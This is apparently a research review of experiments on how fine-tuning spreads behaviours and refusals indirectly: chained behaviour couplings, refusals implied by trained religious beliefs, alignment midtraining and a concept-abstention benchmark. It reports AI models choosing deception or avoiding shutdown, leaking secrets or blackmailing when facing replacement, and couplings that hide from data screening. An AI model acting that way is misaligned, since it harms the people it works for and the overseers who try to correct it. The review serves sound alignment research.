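| Steering with the overlap removed, best setting | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Unlearning before the second stage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse direction: the other behaviour trained | 100 | 97 | 0 |

The low rates in the first row might not come from the link alone. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents included explicit exclusions, such as the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model that learned this rule would avoid acacias after being taught to like cats, even if the link were not selective.

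The Ducky instructions contain no such exclusions, and the rates for Ducky were still 0 and 4 per cent, so the exclusions can't be the whole explanation. The Ducky documents may still contain some contrast. About a sixth of the texts were novel excerpts, and for every character the instructions for these also called for another character without the pattern.

Another difference between owls and cats is that only owls appear in the Acaciawl documents. Training on anything the documents describe might bring out the other behaviours in them, whether or not the two were paired. Hahm and colleagues built a separate document set for each character, so their experiments can't test this possibility. A simple check would be to train one model on all three sets and then teach it to prefer owls. If the pairings matter, the model should come to prefer acacias without also expressing a desire to conquer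 humanity.

### A chain of two pairings

In the chain test, for each character, Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that paired the untrained behaviour with a third behaviour. Ducky's third behaviour was recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Acaciawl's was naming the South Korean city of Gumi as a favourite, and Quanquer's was wanting a Dyson sphere (a vast structure for capturing a star's energy) around Polaris. The new documents did not use the characters' names. An AI model checked all 8,098 documents and found none that described the first and third behaviours together.

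Training on the first behaviour alone then produced the third in 100, 71 and 64 per cent of answers. The third behaviour never appeared after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone. This matters for developers who screen training data, because they could not find the connection between explaining science like a duck and recommending whisky in any single document.

The effect does not seem to weaken with distance. In the human experiment by Amd and colleagues, the emotional response had nearly vanished at the same number of steps, whereas here the third behaviour appeared about as often as the second had in the main experiment. But the comparison is rough because the behaviours differ so much. It may be easier to get a model to name a favourite city than to turn against its users.

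The documents also gave the model reasons to connect the behaviours. The character recommends whisky because it expects the gift to cause trouble between the user and the friend, and Quanquer's counterpart thinks a Dyson sphere will help it rule humanity. The link was most direct in the instructions for Acaciawl, which described a preference for acacias as a marker of having Gumi as a favourite city. A model could therefore infer the third behaviour from the second, so these links are closer to implied beliefs than to co-occurrence alone.

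The chain result would be much stronger with another arm, in which a model is trained on only the second set of documents. If that model also recommended whisky after learning the duck voice, the behaviour would not depend on the chain. The selectivity test makes this unlikely, but Hahm and colleagues ran it only for single pairings.

### When does the model join the links?

Rats can come to fear the sound during conditioning, through mediated learning, or only at test, through chaining. Similarly, the model may have acquired the acacia preference while learning to prefer owls, or it may infer it only when someone asks about trees.

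The prompting experiment shows that a model can combine what it learned from the documents with a preference given in the prompt while answering, without further training. Hahm and colleagues skipped the second stage and instead put a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In one version, they told the model that it strongly prefers owls. When they then asked about its favourite tree, it often chose the acacia. Averaged over three wordings, the untrained behaviour appeared in 45 to 56 per cent of answers, although single wordings ranged from 21 to 73 per cent. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

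Activation steering supports the same conclusion. This technique adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. To make the owl vector, the researchers averaged the activations over answers expressing a preference for owls and subtracted the average over contrasting answers, such as preferences for eagles. Adding this vector made the model favour acacias too.

Perhaps the owl vector simply contained some of the acacia preference. To test this, the researchers built a vector for acacias and removed from the owl vector everything that pointed in the acacia direction. With v for the owl vector and u for the acacia vector, the corrected vector is

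v − (⟨v, u⟩ / ‖u‖²) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far the two vectors point the same way. Steering with the corrected vector still brought out the acacia preference, so a linear overlap between the two directions does not fully explain it. The percentages in the table are less impressive than they look, however. Each is the best result from a search over 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten answers per setting. The comparison with the model that had not seen the documents is more informative, because there the same search found no effect at any setting.

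Neither experiment shows what happens during fine-tuning. The second stage may also strengthen the acacia preference directly, as mediated learning would. In the unlearning experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained the model before the second stage to give a lower probability to answers that showed the untrained behaviour, and the behaviour then never appeared. This result is expected under both accounts, because the training suppressed the behaviour itself and not just its link to the other one. It does show that a developer can block a coupling they already know about.

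A different experiment could distinguish between the accounts. For the second stage, Hahm and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and stores what it learns in a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Researchers could train an owl adapter on the original model, which has no link between owls and acacias, and attach it to the model trained on the documents. If the combined model preferred acacias, it must have joined the links during the test. Researchers could also train an owl adapter on the document model and attach it to the original model. If the original model then preferred acacias, the adapter must have stored that preference during the second stage. An adapter may work poorly on weights it was not trained with, so the researchers would first have to check that the preference for owls survived the move.

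Older work gives a reason to doubt that models can chain separately learned facts at test time. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but on questions that required combining two separately learned facts, they did no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. Yet the chains in Hahm and colleagues' experiment worked in Qwen3.5-9B with written reasoning switched off.

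The two results may be compatible because the tasks differ. A two-hop question names one thing, and the model has to identify a second thing to find a third. "What is your favourite city?" doesn't require that intermediate step. If training has made the model answer like a certain kind of speaker, it only has to keep doing so.

### A shared character or an association between concepts

Hahm and colleagues designed the experiment around the hypothesis that fine-tuning on a behaviour selects a persona associated with it, and that the model then shows the persona's other behaviours too. Under this hypothesis, the model prefers acacias because it is answering as Acaciawl would, and owls and acacias need not be associated in any other way. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) takes a related view, that the persona evoked by the training context, relative to the model's default persona, determines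 how far a learned behaviour spreads.

The reverse experiment provides some evidence for this. Training the model to discourage friendships never made it explain science like a rubber duck. A simple two-way association should have produced at least some duck talk. But the training answers discouraged friendships in ordinary prose, which is not how Ducky speaks. If fine-tuning works by selecting a likely speaker, those answers are evidence that the speaker is not Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the ordinary style competed with the duck style, but they did not test it. For Acaciawl and Quanquer, whose behaviours involve no special voice, the coupling worked in both directions.

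Documents can also affect later training by giving meaning to a label that isn't tied to a character. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents in which the token marks a special mode where AI systems may behave unsafely. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. The model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same system prompts but wasn't trained on the documents. So the meaning the documents gave the token limited how far the unsafe behaviour spread. This worked in a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

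Even that token stands for a situation in which an AI system behaves differently. The link between Tarnholt and cinnabar, by contrast, connects a town with a mineral and doesn't involve any speaker's behaviour. We therefore can't infer from the results for Ducky and the others whether training a model to refuse questions about cinnabar would also make it refuse questions about hotels in Tarnholt.

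### Related experiments find weaker effects

No independent replication of *Behavioral Couplings* seems to have appeared so far. The closest work is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used six models to repeat an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues. The documents connected a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or America. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on answers in favour of cream cheese and measured whether the models had become more pro-affordability or more pro-America.

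Baines and colleagues calculated the effect with the same formula as the four-arm test. The table gives the results, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Gemma | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Qwen | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
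| Nemo | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Granite | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

Six of the 12 effects are clearly positive, one is marginal and five are indistinguishable from zero. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both attitudes. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation between models may be due to chance.

The contrast with Hahm and colleagues may arise partly because the documents alone changed the attitudes. For three of the six models, the versions trained on the America documents were more favourable to America without the cream-cheese training than with it. Documents about Ducky never had a comparable effect, perhaps because they describe someone else's unusual behaviour, while Li and colleagues' method uses documents about how the model itself should behave. Rare behaviours also start at a rate of zero, so any increase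 is easy to see.

In their main experiments, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a charter of seven rules for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that needed only five of the rules and tested them on the other two. The documents raised compliance with the two untrained rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank further when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them.

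Fine-tuning on some of the behaviours in the documents can suppress the others. Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, Python 4, and taught its rules through documents. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air followed four of the rules in 75 per cent of test cases. After training on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that demonstrated four other rules, it followed the first four in only 50 per cent. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 48 to 9 per cent. This surprised the researchers. Perhaps the examples taught the models a complete way of writing Python 4 that happened to leave out the first four rules. Training on owls could not have this effect on trees, because a model naming its favourite animal has no occasion to mention or omit a tree.

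Conflicting examples can also weaken a link learned from documents. In a version of the ship task where following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice throughout fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air later followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 2 per cent of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 per cent. If links between topics are equally fragile, a few helpful answers about Tarnholt in the harmless half of the refusal training might stop refusals from spreading to questions about Tarnholt.

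### Conditioning within a conversation

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests conditioning without training the model. It includes 100 short conversations in which a cue is paired with a bad outcome over four turns, for instance a keyword that appears before a software tool fails. After two turns on something else, the cue returns, and the model passes if its first response avoids the problem.

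The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, passed 70 per cent of these tests, GPT-5 passed 64 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 42 per cent. Five doctoral students each scored 100 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Models averaged 17.6 per cent on tasks that required them to hold back a default behaviour and 75 per cent on tasks that required them to adopt a preference, a difference that is relevant to refusals.

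This is ordinary conditioning, because each cue appears directly with the bad outcome. Adding an earlier phase that pairs two harmless cues would make it sensory preconditioning. That experiment would be easy to run, but a model can look back at every earlier turn of a conversation while it answers. A positive result would show that the model can connect the cues when all the evidence is in the conversation, but would provide little evidence about links stored in its weights.

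Other studies that borrow from conditioning have the same limitation for this purpose, since none includes an intermediate link:

- Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, gave six models paired items and measured how their internal representations changed. Moderately similar items became less alike.
- *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) gave a model stored memories of frightening scenes and tested it on new scenes that resembled them to different degrees.
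- *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) studied effects such as blocking in simplified language-model architectures. In blocking, a cue gains no strength because it always appears with another cue that already predicts the outcome.

### Rebuilding the design with refusals

No published experiment appears to have used this design with refusal as the trained behaviour. The smallest change to Hahm and colleagues' version would be to invent an assistant that declines to discuss two unrelated topics, cinnabar and Tarnholt. Researchers would train a model on documents about this assistant, fine-tune it to refuse questions about cinnabar, and then ask it about hotels in Tarnholt.

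A positive result would be easy to misread, because the documents would already contain the refusal about Tarnholt and the fine-tuning would only have to elicit it. This differs from sensory preconditioning, where the first phase contains nothing frightening. The existing experiment differs in the same way, since the Ducky documents describe the hostility to friendships from the start.

A stricter version would leave refusals and characters out of the documents altogether. They would only place Tarnholt and cinnabar together, in the manner of travel guides or local histories, and the first refusal would come in the second stage. If the model then declined to recommend a hotel, the refusal itself would have moved from one topic to the other. Besides the controls already described for the four-arm test, the experiments on couplings suggest several others:

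- **Separate mentions.** One model would receive the same amount of text about Tarnholt and about cinnabar, but never in the same document.
- **A different refusal.** Another would receive the paired documents and then learn to refuse questions about orpiment. The documents should mention orpiment too, without connecting it to Tarnholt, and should contain no statements that rule out other combinations.
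- **A broken chain.** To test a longer chain, one set of documents would connect Tarnholt with a festival and another would connect the festival with cinnabar. An extra model would receive only one of the sets.

At first, the helpful half of the fine-tuning data should contain nothing about Tarnholt. Later runs could add a few answered questions about the town to find out how many it takes to remove the effect.

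The test would also need many more questions. If about 10 per cent of answers were refusals in every arm, 150 different questions per arm would give the indirect transfer a standard error of about 5 points, so a transfer of 10 points would be barely detectable. Several training runs per arm would show how much of the result depends on chance in training. The judge in *Behavioral Couplings* had a separate label for refusals but also applied it to answers with no substance, which a refusal study would have to count separately.

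General spread could also serve as a reference point. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to show a single trait, such as sycophancy, and found that the trait's rates in two domains often follow a straight line when plotted on the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. If refusals follow a similar line, researchers could estimate it from models without the link and check whether models with the link refuse more questions about Tarnholt than the line predicts.

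Steering would be harder to adapt. A vector made from refusals about cinnabar would probably contain much of the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that causes it to refuse in general. Adding the vector could make the model decline questions about any town. The adapter experiment avoids this problem because a refusal adapter trained without the documents can be tested on Tarnholt before and after it is attached to a model that has the link.

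## Experiments that train a belief and test for refusals it implies

In the experiments with Ducky and the other characters, the documents already described the behaviour that later appeared. A stricter approach is to teach a model that something is wrong, without showing it any refusals to help with that thing, and then ask it to help. For example, a model that has learned to call contraception immoral might or might not refuse to write an essay in favour of it. *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (2025), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, describes two small experiments of this kind.

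### Catholic views without Catholic refusals

Murder and bomb-making would be poor subjects for this test because a base model's training data includes web conversations in which chatbots refuse to help with them. Once a developer fine-tunes the model to answer like a chatbot, it may copy those refusals even if no fine-tuning example contains one. Catholic teaching avoids much of this problem because it condemns things that chatbots normally help with.

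1a3orn fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 6,000 questions with answers:

- 45 per cent were ordinary answers on subjects such as mathematics, geography and history.
- 45 per cent expressed Catholic views and never declined a request.
- 10 per cent were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality.

Another AI model, DeepSeek, wrote the answers. In the Catholic part, it answered as a believer, affirming the Church's teaching rather than just reporting it. Some questions were directly about morals, such as whether abortion is always wrong. Others only gave the model a chance to reveal its outlook, such as by naming an underrated thirteenth-century thinker. The refusals were responses to gibberish, questions that needed live information, and questions that were too broad. 1a3orn read about 320 of them to check that none appealed to right, wrong or harm.

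The test consisted of about 40 requests that a strict Catholic would probably turn down, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion. An AI judge counted 80 per cent of the answers as refusals. The model also refused about three (8 per cent) of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. One of these asked why the usual arguments against communism are false, and refusing it was arguably correct because the Church has teachings against communism. The model also refused to help a user persuade a friend to give up online games, on the grounds that this was manipulative.

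The wording of the refusals suggests that the model combined two parts of its training. In its non-moral refusals, the model often explained that obeying the command would require something it lacked, such as live information. When it declined to argue for abortion, it used the same sentence but ended it by saying that obeying "would require advocating for a morally evil act".

### Why the unrelated refusals mattered

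1a3orn also trained a version without the non-moral refusals, on equal parts ordinary and Catholic answers. This model refused only about 17 per cent of the requests contrary to Catholic teaching, and deflected or half-answered another 17 per cent or so. The table includes a second experiment, on an invented religion called Gramenism, and one comparison that the post does not report.

| Fine-tuning data | Requests contrary to the religion refused | Unrelated requests refused |
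|---|---|---|
| Catholic views and non-moral refusals | 80% | 8% |
| Catholic views only | 17% | not reported |
| Gramenist views and non-moral refusals | about 60% | not reported |
| Non-moral refusals only | not reported | not reported |

All the mixtures also contained ordinary answers. With 40 questions, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 65 to 90 per cent for the first Catholic model and 9 to 32 per cent for the second, so random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the gap.

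The second model had still learned the beliefs. When a user asked for three reasons why abortion is good, it replied that abortion is not good, listed three reasons that supporters give, and finished by calling abortion always wrong. The judge counted this as an acceptance. So the model lacked the habit of declining, which did not appear in any of its 6,000 training examples.

According to 1a3orn, a model that answers every question, even muddled ones, is imitating an unusually compliant speaker, who would not raise moral objections either. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on answers alone makes openings such as "I cannot" very improbable, and adding a few hundred refusals makes them probable again. Researchers could compare these explanations by replacing the refusals with other kinds of resistance, such as asking what a confused user meant or correcting a false premise. If the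 model then refused more requests on Catholic grounds, the kind of speaker it imitates would matter, not just the probability of those openings.

The missing comparison makes it harder to say how many refusals came from the beliefs. In terms of the four-arm test, the Catholic views are the link and the non-moral refusals are the refusal training, so the indirect transfer is

(80 − 17) − (R01 − R00)

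R01 is the refusal rate of a model trained on non-moral refusals but no Catholic views, and R00 is the rate of a model trained on neither. If refusal training alone had raised refusals of these requests by 63 points, there would be no indirect transfer. That seems unlikely, because the model refused only 8 per cent of unrelated requests. But the 8 per cent is not a substitute for R01, because abortion is a contested subject and a base model may have picked up chatbots' reluctance to take sides on it.

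1a3orn calls all the experiments preliminary and doesn't consider AI judges particularly reliable, although the results matched 1a3orn's own impression from reading the answers. 1a3orn reports that refusals also rose in a smaller model with 4 billion parameters.

### A religion that no model had read about

A base model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text by and about Catholics, presumably with many cases of Catholics refusing to take part in things they condemn. The Catholic examples may therefore have led the model to imitate a familiar kind of speaker, including that speaker's refusals, without needing to infer what the beliefs imply.

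1a3orn invented a religion, Gramenism, to remove those examples. Its followers believe that their god, the Eternal Blade, is present in all grasses and that evil enters the world through monoculture. They therefore avoid bread and alcohol made from a single grain, don't habitually eat alone, and abhor lawns with only one kind of grass. The model learned this from question-and-answer pairs based on several differently worded catechisms. The training set had 12,000 examples in the same proportions as before, and again none contained a refusal on religious grounds.

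The resulting model refused about 60 per cent of the requests that went against Gramenism. Nobody had refused anything on Gramenist grounds before, so the model could not have copied these refusals from its earlier training data. It could still have relied on a general pattern, because believers in many real religions decline forbidden food and defend their faith against mockery. The experiment shows that a model can extend that pattern to new taboos, but not that it could get from a belief to a refusal without one.

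Some of the 60 per cent is also less indirect than it looks. For instance, the model refused to explain why Gramenism is dumb, but its training examples included a user who called the religion dumb and an answer defending it. A request for help planting a monoculture lawn is a better test, because the model has to apply a rule to something the user wants to do. The model refused this too, but said that it would have to provide "harmful or misleading information" and did not mention the religion. The post doesn't report separate refusal rates for the two kinds of request.

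The model still answered questions unrelated to Gramenism, though the post gives no figure. Its answers sometimes drew on the religion. For example, when asked why liberal economics is false, it gave three Gramenist reasons, including that markets promote monoculture.

### The bread recipe

The model did not always learn the religion correctly. When a user asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, it gave one and added that the bread honours "the divine unity of one grain", which is the opposite of what Gramenism teaches.

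The model had evidently learned that grain and unity matter to Gramenists, but it described something they prohibit as virtuous. If associating single-grain bread with the religion's taboos were enough to cause a refusal, the model should have refused here. Instead, its answer was consistent with the wrong belief it expressed. One answer isn't conclusive, but this is the kind of failure we would expect if refusals depend on the model's beliefs.

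It also means that the refusal rate depends on both how many taboos the model has learned and how often it refuses requests it takes to be forbidden. A model that had learned three-quarters of the taboos and refused 80 per cent of the requests it took to be forbidden would refuse 60 per cent overall. Its beliefs would lead to refusals as reliably as those of a model that knew every taboo and refused 80 per cent. Researchers could separate the two quantities by first asking the model what Gramenism teaches about bread, lawns and so on, and then calculating the refusal rate only for the taboos it states correctly.

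It makes sense to check that the model holds the belief before testing for refusals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cites work by Slocum and colleagues in which training on synthetic documents sometimes failed to implant a belief, especially when the belief was implausible.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Other researchers have taught models values by training them on documents instead of conversations. Most measured how a model acts or reasons, not whether it refuses, so their results help answer the first half of the question, whether training on descriptions changes behaviour that the training did not cover.

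In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems in these documents behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

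The researchers then gave the models questions that each described a scenario with two possible actions, one of which involved something like deception or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these questions. Another 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

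| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had almost the same effect on both sets of questions, so the models had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. But they did not have to generalise far, because all the questions concern an AI assistant facing temptation and both sets come from writing on AI safety. The ordinary model also started close to 50 per cent, the score expected from random guessing, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to tell the two options apart.

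The effect persisted after later training. All the models received the same instruction and preference training and were tested with a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used far less text and found a much less durable effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with good results and with being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The documents did not include any statement that the model ought to care about animals, so the training relied more on association than on stated beliefs.

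The model trained on documents scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content scored 40 per cent. But the first model had seen about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second only 0.19 million, so the format may not explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it might have favoured answers that used phrases from the documents.

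The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Tice and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much synthetic text, which may be why their effect lasted longer. The animal test also gives low scores to a model that refuses to discuss a scenario, so it can't show whether a compassionate model would refuse to help with something cruel, such as designing a more crowded poultry shed.

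### Documents and demonstrations together

The Catholic model needed beliefs from one part of its training and refusals from another. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who devised the cream-cheese experiment, divided training in a similar way in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained a model on documents that discussed how it should behave and why, then on ordinary conversations that showed the behaviour. Then they put the model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might soon be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets.

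Training on documents and conversations together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Neither alone reduced it nearly as much. The conversations contained no email accounts or software tools, so the models applied what they learned to a very different setting.

Explaining the rules also helped. When the documents stated five rules without reasons, the models sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases, and in 2 per cent after Li and colleagues added the values behind each rule. An equally long version with more detailed rules but no reasons reduced the rate only to 12 per cent.

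Anthropic found something similar in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the test. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

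In a third dataset, which is closer to the Catholic experiment, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the conversations with explanations, with about a tenth of the text. As with the Catholic views, training a model to say what is right changed what it did. Unlike the model in the Catholic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through extensive safety training, so it didn't need to learn how to decline.

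Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that an assistant's unfamiliar claims in a chat may instead teach it that assistants make things up. If they are right, 1a3orn might have taught Gramenism more reliably with documents than with conversations.

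### Models that state a belief and act against it

A model can describe a belief correctly and still not act on it. In Baines and colleagues' experiment on ships and crews, fine-tuning on a few examples that favoured profit made a model largely stop following the charter. In conversation, however, it still described the charter about as well, and endorsed it about as often, as the version trained without those examples.

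Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it answers to copy, produced a similar split. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma models on cases where the charter and profit agreed, then tested them on cases where the two conflicted. Documents about the charter had raised how often the models followed it by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but raised it by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a version with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

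The same gap between stating a belief and acting on it can appear without conflicting examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used documents about which behaviours the authorities reward. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a model could not simply imitate the behaviour described. In early experiments, models reliably stated the new belief when asked but often did not act on it in other tasks.

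Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection among their experimental models, where those that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. But the models had been trained on different amounts of constitutional text, which could have improved all three. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

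It is also still disputed whether the effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the experiments by Tice and colleagues. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects tended to disappear when models went through reasoning training, and that more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. So a belief that produces refusals in a small, freshly fine-tuned model may not produce them in a finished product.

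1a3orn makes no claim about finished products. According to the post, developers want refusals for a mixture of corporate, safety and ethical reasons, so chatbots probably learn many of them by rote rather than from an ethical outlook.

### Warnings that taught the thing they warned against

One experiment had the opposite result. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on code with security flaws. One version of the training data presented the flawed code as correct, and another labelled it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". The test prompts asked for ordinary functions, such as database queries, that a programmer can write either safely or unsafely.

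The model produced insecure code in 16.7 per cent of answers before fine-tuning, 83.3 per cent after training on the unlabelled code and 76.7 per cent after training on the code with warnings. The model trained on warnings used the warning format in every answer, including the roughly one quarter that did not contain the flaws. It had therefore learned to attach warnings to code without learning what the warnings were for.

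The results do not quite support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the warnings gave essentially no protection. The paper doesn't give a sample size, but the rates of insecure code before fine-tuning and after each kind of training are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each may rest on only 30 answers. In that case, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two kinds of training runs from about 14 points more insecure code with the warnings to 27 points less, so the warnings could have helped noticeably. The increase in insecure code after fine-tuning is much too large to be chance.

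In a third version, the training data explained the flaws in prose and contained no insecure code. The model then produced insecure code in 33.3 per cent of answers. With samples of 30, that is not clearly different from the starting rate.

### What separates the cases

The Catholic model learned to refuse what its training text condemned, but the coding model learned to write the insecure code that its training text warned against. This is most likely because the coding model's training text included the insecure code itself, and fine-tuning makes every word of an answer more probable, even under a warning label. The Catholic answers condemned abortion without ever helping anyone argue for it. This explanation fits the finding that most of the effect disappeared when prose descriptions replaced the code.

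However, bad behaviour can appear in the training text without doing much harm. The documents about well-behaved AI often described the AI considering the bad action before rejecting it. The important difference from the labelled code may be what comes next in the text. A model trained to predict the next word learns from those documents that a temptation leads to a good choice, and from the labelled code that a warning leads to a security flaw. Even the documents about badly behaved AI had only a small effect, and none on the questions without matching documents.

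The coding model's test was also harder. A request for arguments in favour of abortion mentions what the Catholic model had learned to condemn, but a request for a database query doesn't mention security flaws, so the coding model would have to recognise a flaw in the code it was about to write. That model had only 3 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the Catholic one. It might have done better if a user had asked outright for an insecure query.

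Researchers could test the first explanation by training on the labelled code while leaving the code itself out of the loss. The model would still read the insecure code and the warnings but would not practise writing the code. If the rate of insecure code then fell back to about 17 per cent, the practice caused the increase. If the rate stayed high, the model would be learning from the association despite the warnings.

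The answer would also affect the test with the invented paint. If a model trained on the sentence "Harlow red contains no cinnabar" then refused, that would suggest that refusals spread by co-occurrence. But Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models learn facts imperfectly from documents that contain negations, so the model might come to believe that the paint does contain cinnabar and refuse for that reason. Researchers would have to ask each model what the paint is made of before counting refusals.

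## How refusal changes with distance from the trained concept

Researchers can test whether refusals follow a model's beliefs by using facts the model has already learned instead of invented ones. For example, any large language model has learned that the Nile is a river, so a model trained to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, while still answering questions about oceans. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) tested hundreds of concepts in this way with a benchmark called SELECT.

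### The SELECT benchmark

The concepts come from YAGO, a database that stores facts as links between things. Vasisht and colleagues started from five broad concepts (products, people, places, organisations and creative works) and followed the "is a" links down through up to six levels of narrower ones. At the bottom they added named examples, such as individual rivers. This produced 394 single concepts. They also built 156 combinations, such as "dumping plastics in rivers".

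They chose harmless concepts because earlier training may already have taught a model to refuse questions about explosives, but not questions about rivers. 1a3orn chose Catholic teaching for much the same reason.

GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each single concept, and the researchers kept 30 of them for testing. They then made a model refuse one concept at a time and calculated three percentages:

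- The abstention rate is the share of questions about the concept itself that the model refuses.
- Generalisation is the share of questions about the concept's descendants, the narrower concepts below it, that the model refuses. For rivers, these include the Nile.
- Specificity is the share of questions about siblings and ancestors that the model still answers. Oceans are a sibling of rivers, and bodies of water are the parent of both.

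A program counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. It agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of 934 replies.

Descendants and siblings are linked to the trained concept in different ways. The Nile is a descendant of "rivers", so a rule against discussing rivers also covers the Nile. Oceans are a sibling because they only share a category with rivers, as orpiment does with cinnabar, so the rule does not by itself cover them.

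### Refusals weaken for narrower concepts

The researchers compared five ways of making a model refuse. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt. The second added six worked examples to the prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. The third, conditional activation steering, checks whether a model's activations for a question resemble those for the concept, and if so adds a vector that causes a refusal.

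Only the last two methods are refusal training. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on questions and answers. The other follows this with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour one of two possible answers.

The table shows average refusal rates. The last column is 100 minus the specificity. The results cover six models for the two prompting methods and four for steering and fine-tuning, because steering and fine-tuning need access to a model's weights.

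| Method | Concept itself | Descendants | Siblings and ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 74.2% | 51.0% | 15.3% |
| Instruction with examples and reasoning | 94.0% | 73.1% | 25.1% |
| Activation steering | 87.2% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7% | 79.4% | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning and preference optimisation | 63.1% | 46.1% | 14.9% |

Every method produced a lower refusal rate for descendants than for the concept itself, by 19 percentage points on average. The drop was 21 to 26 points for prompting and steering, but only 7 for supervised fine-tuning.

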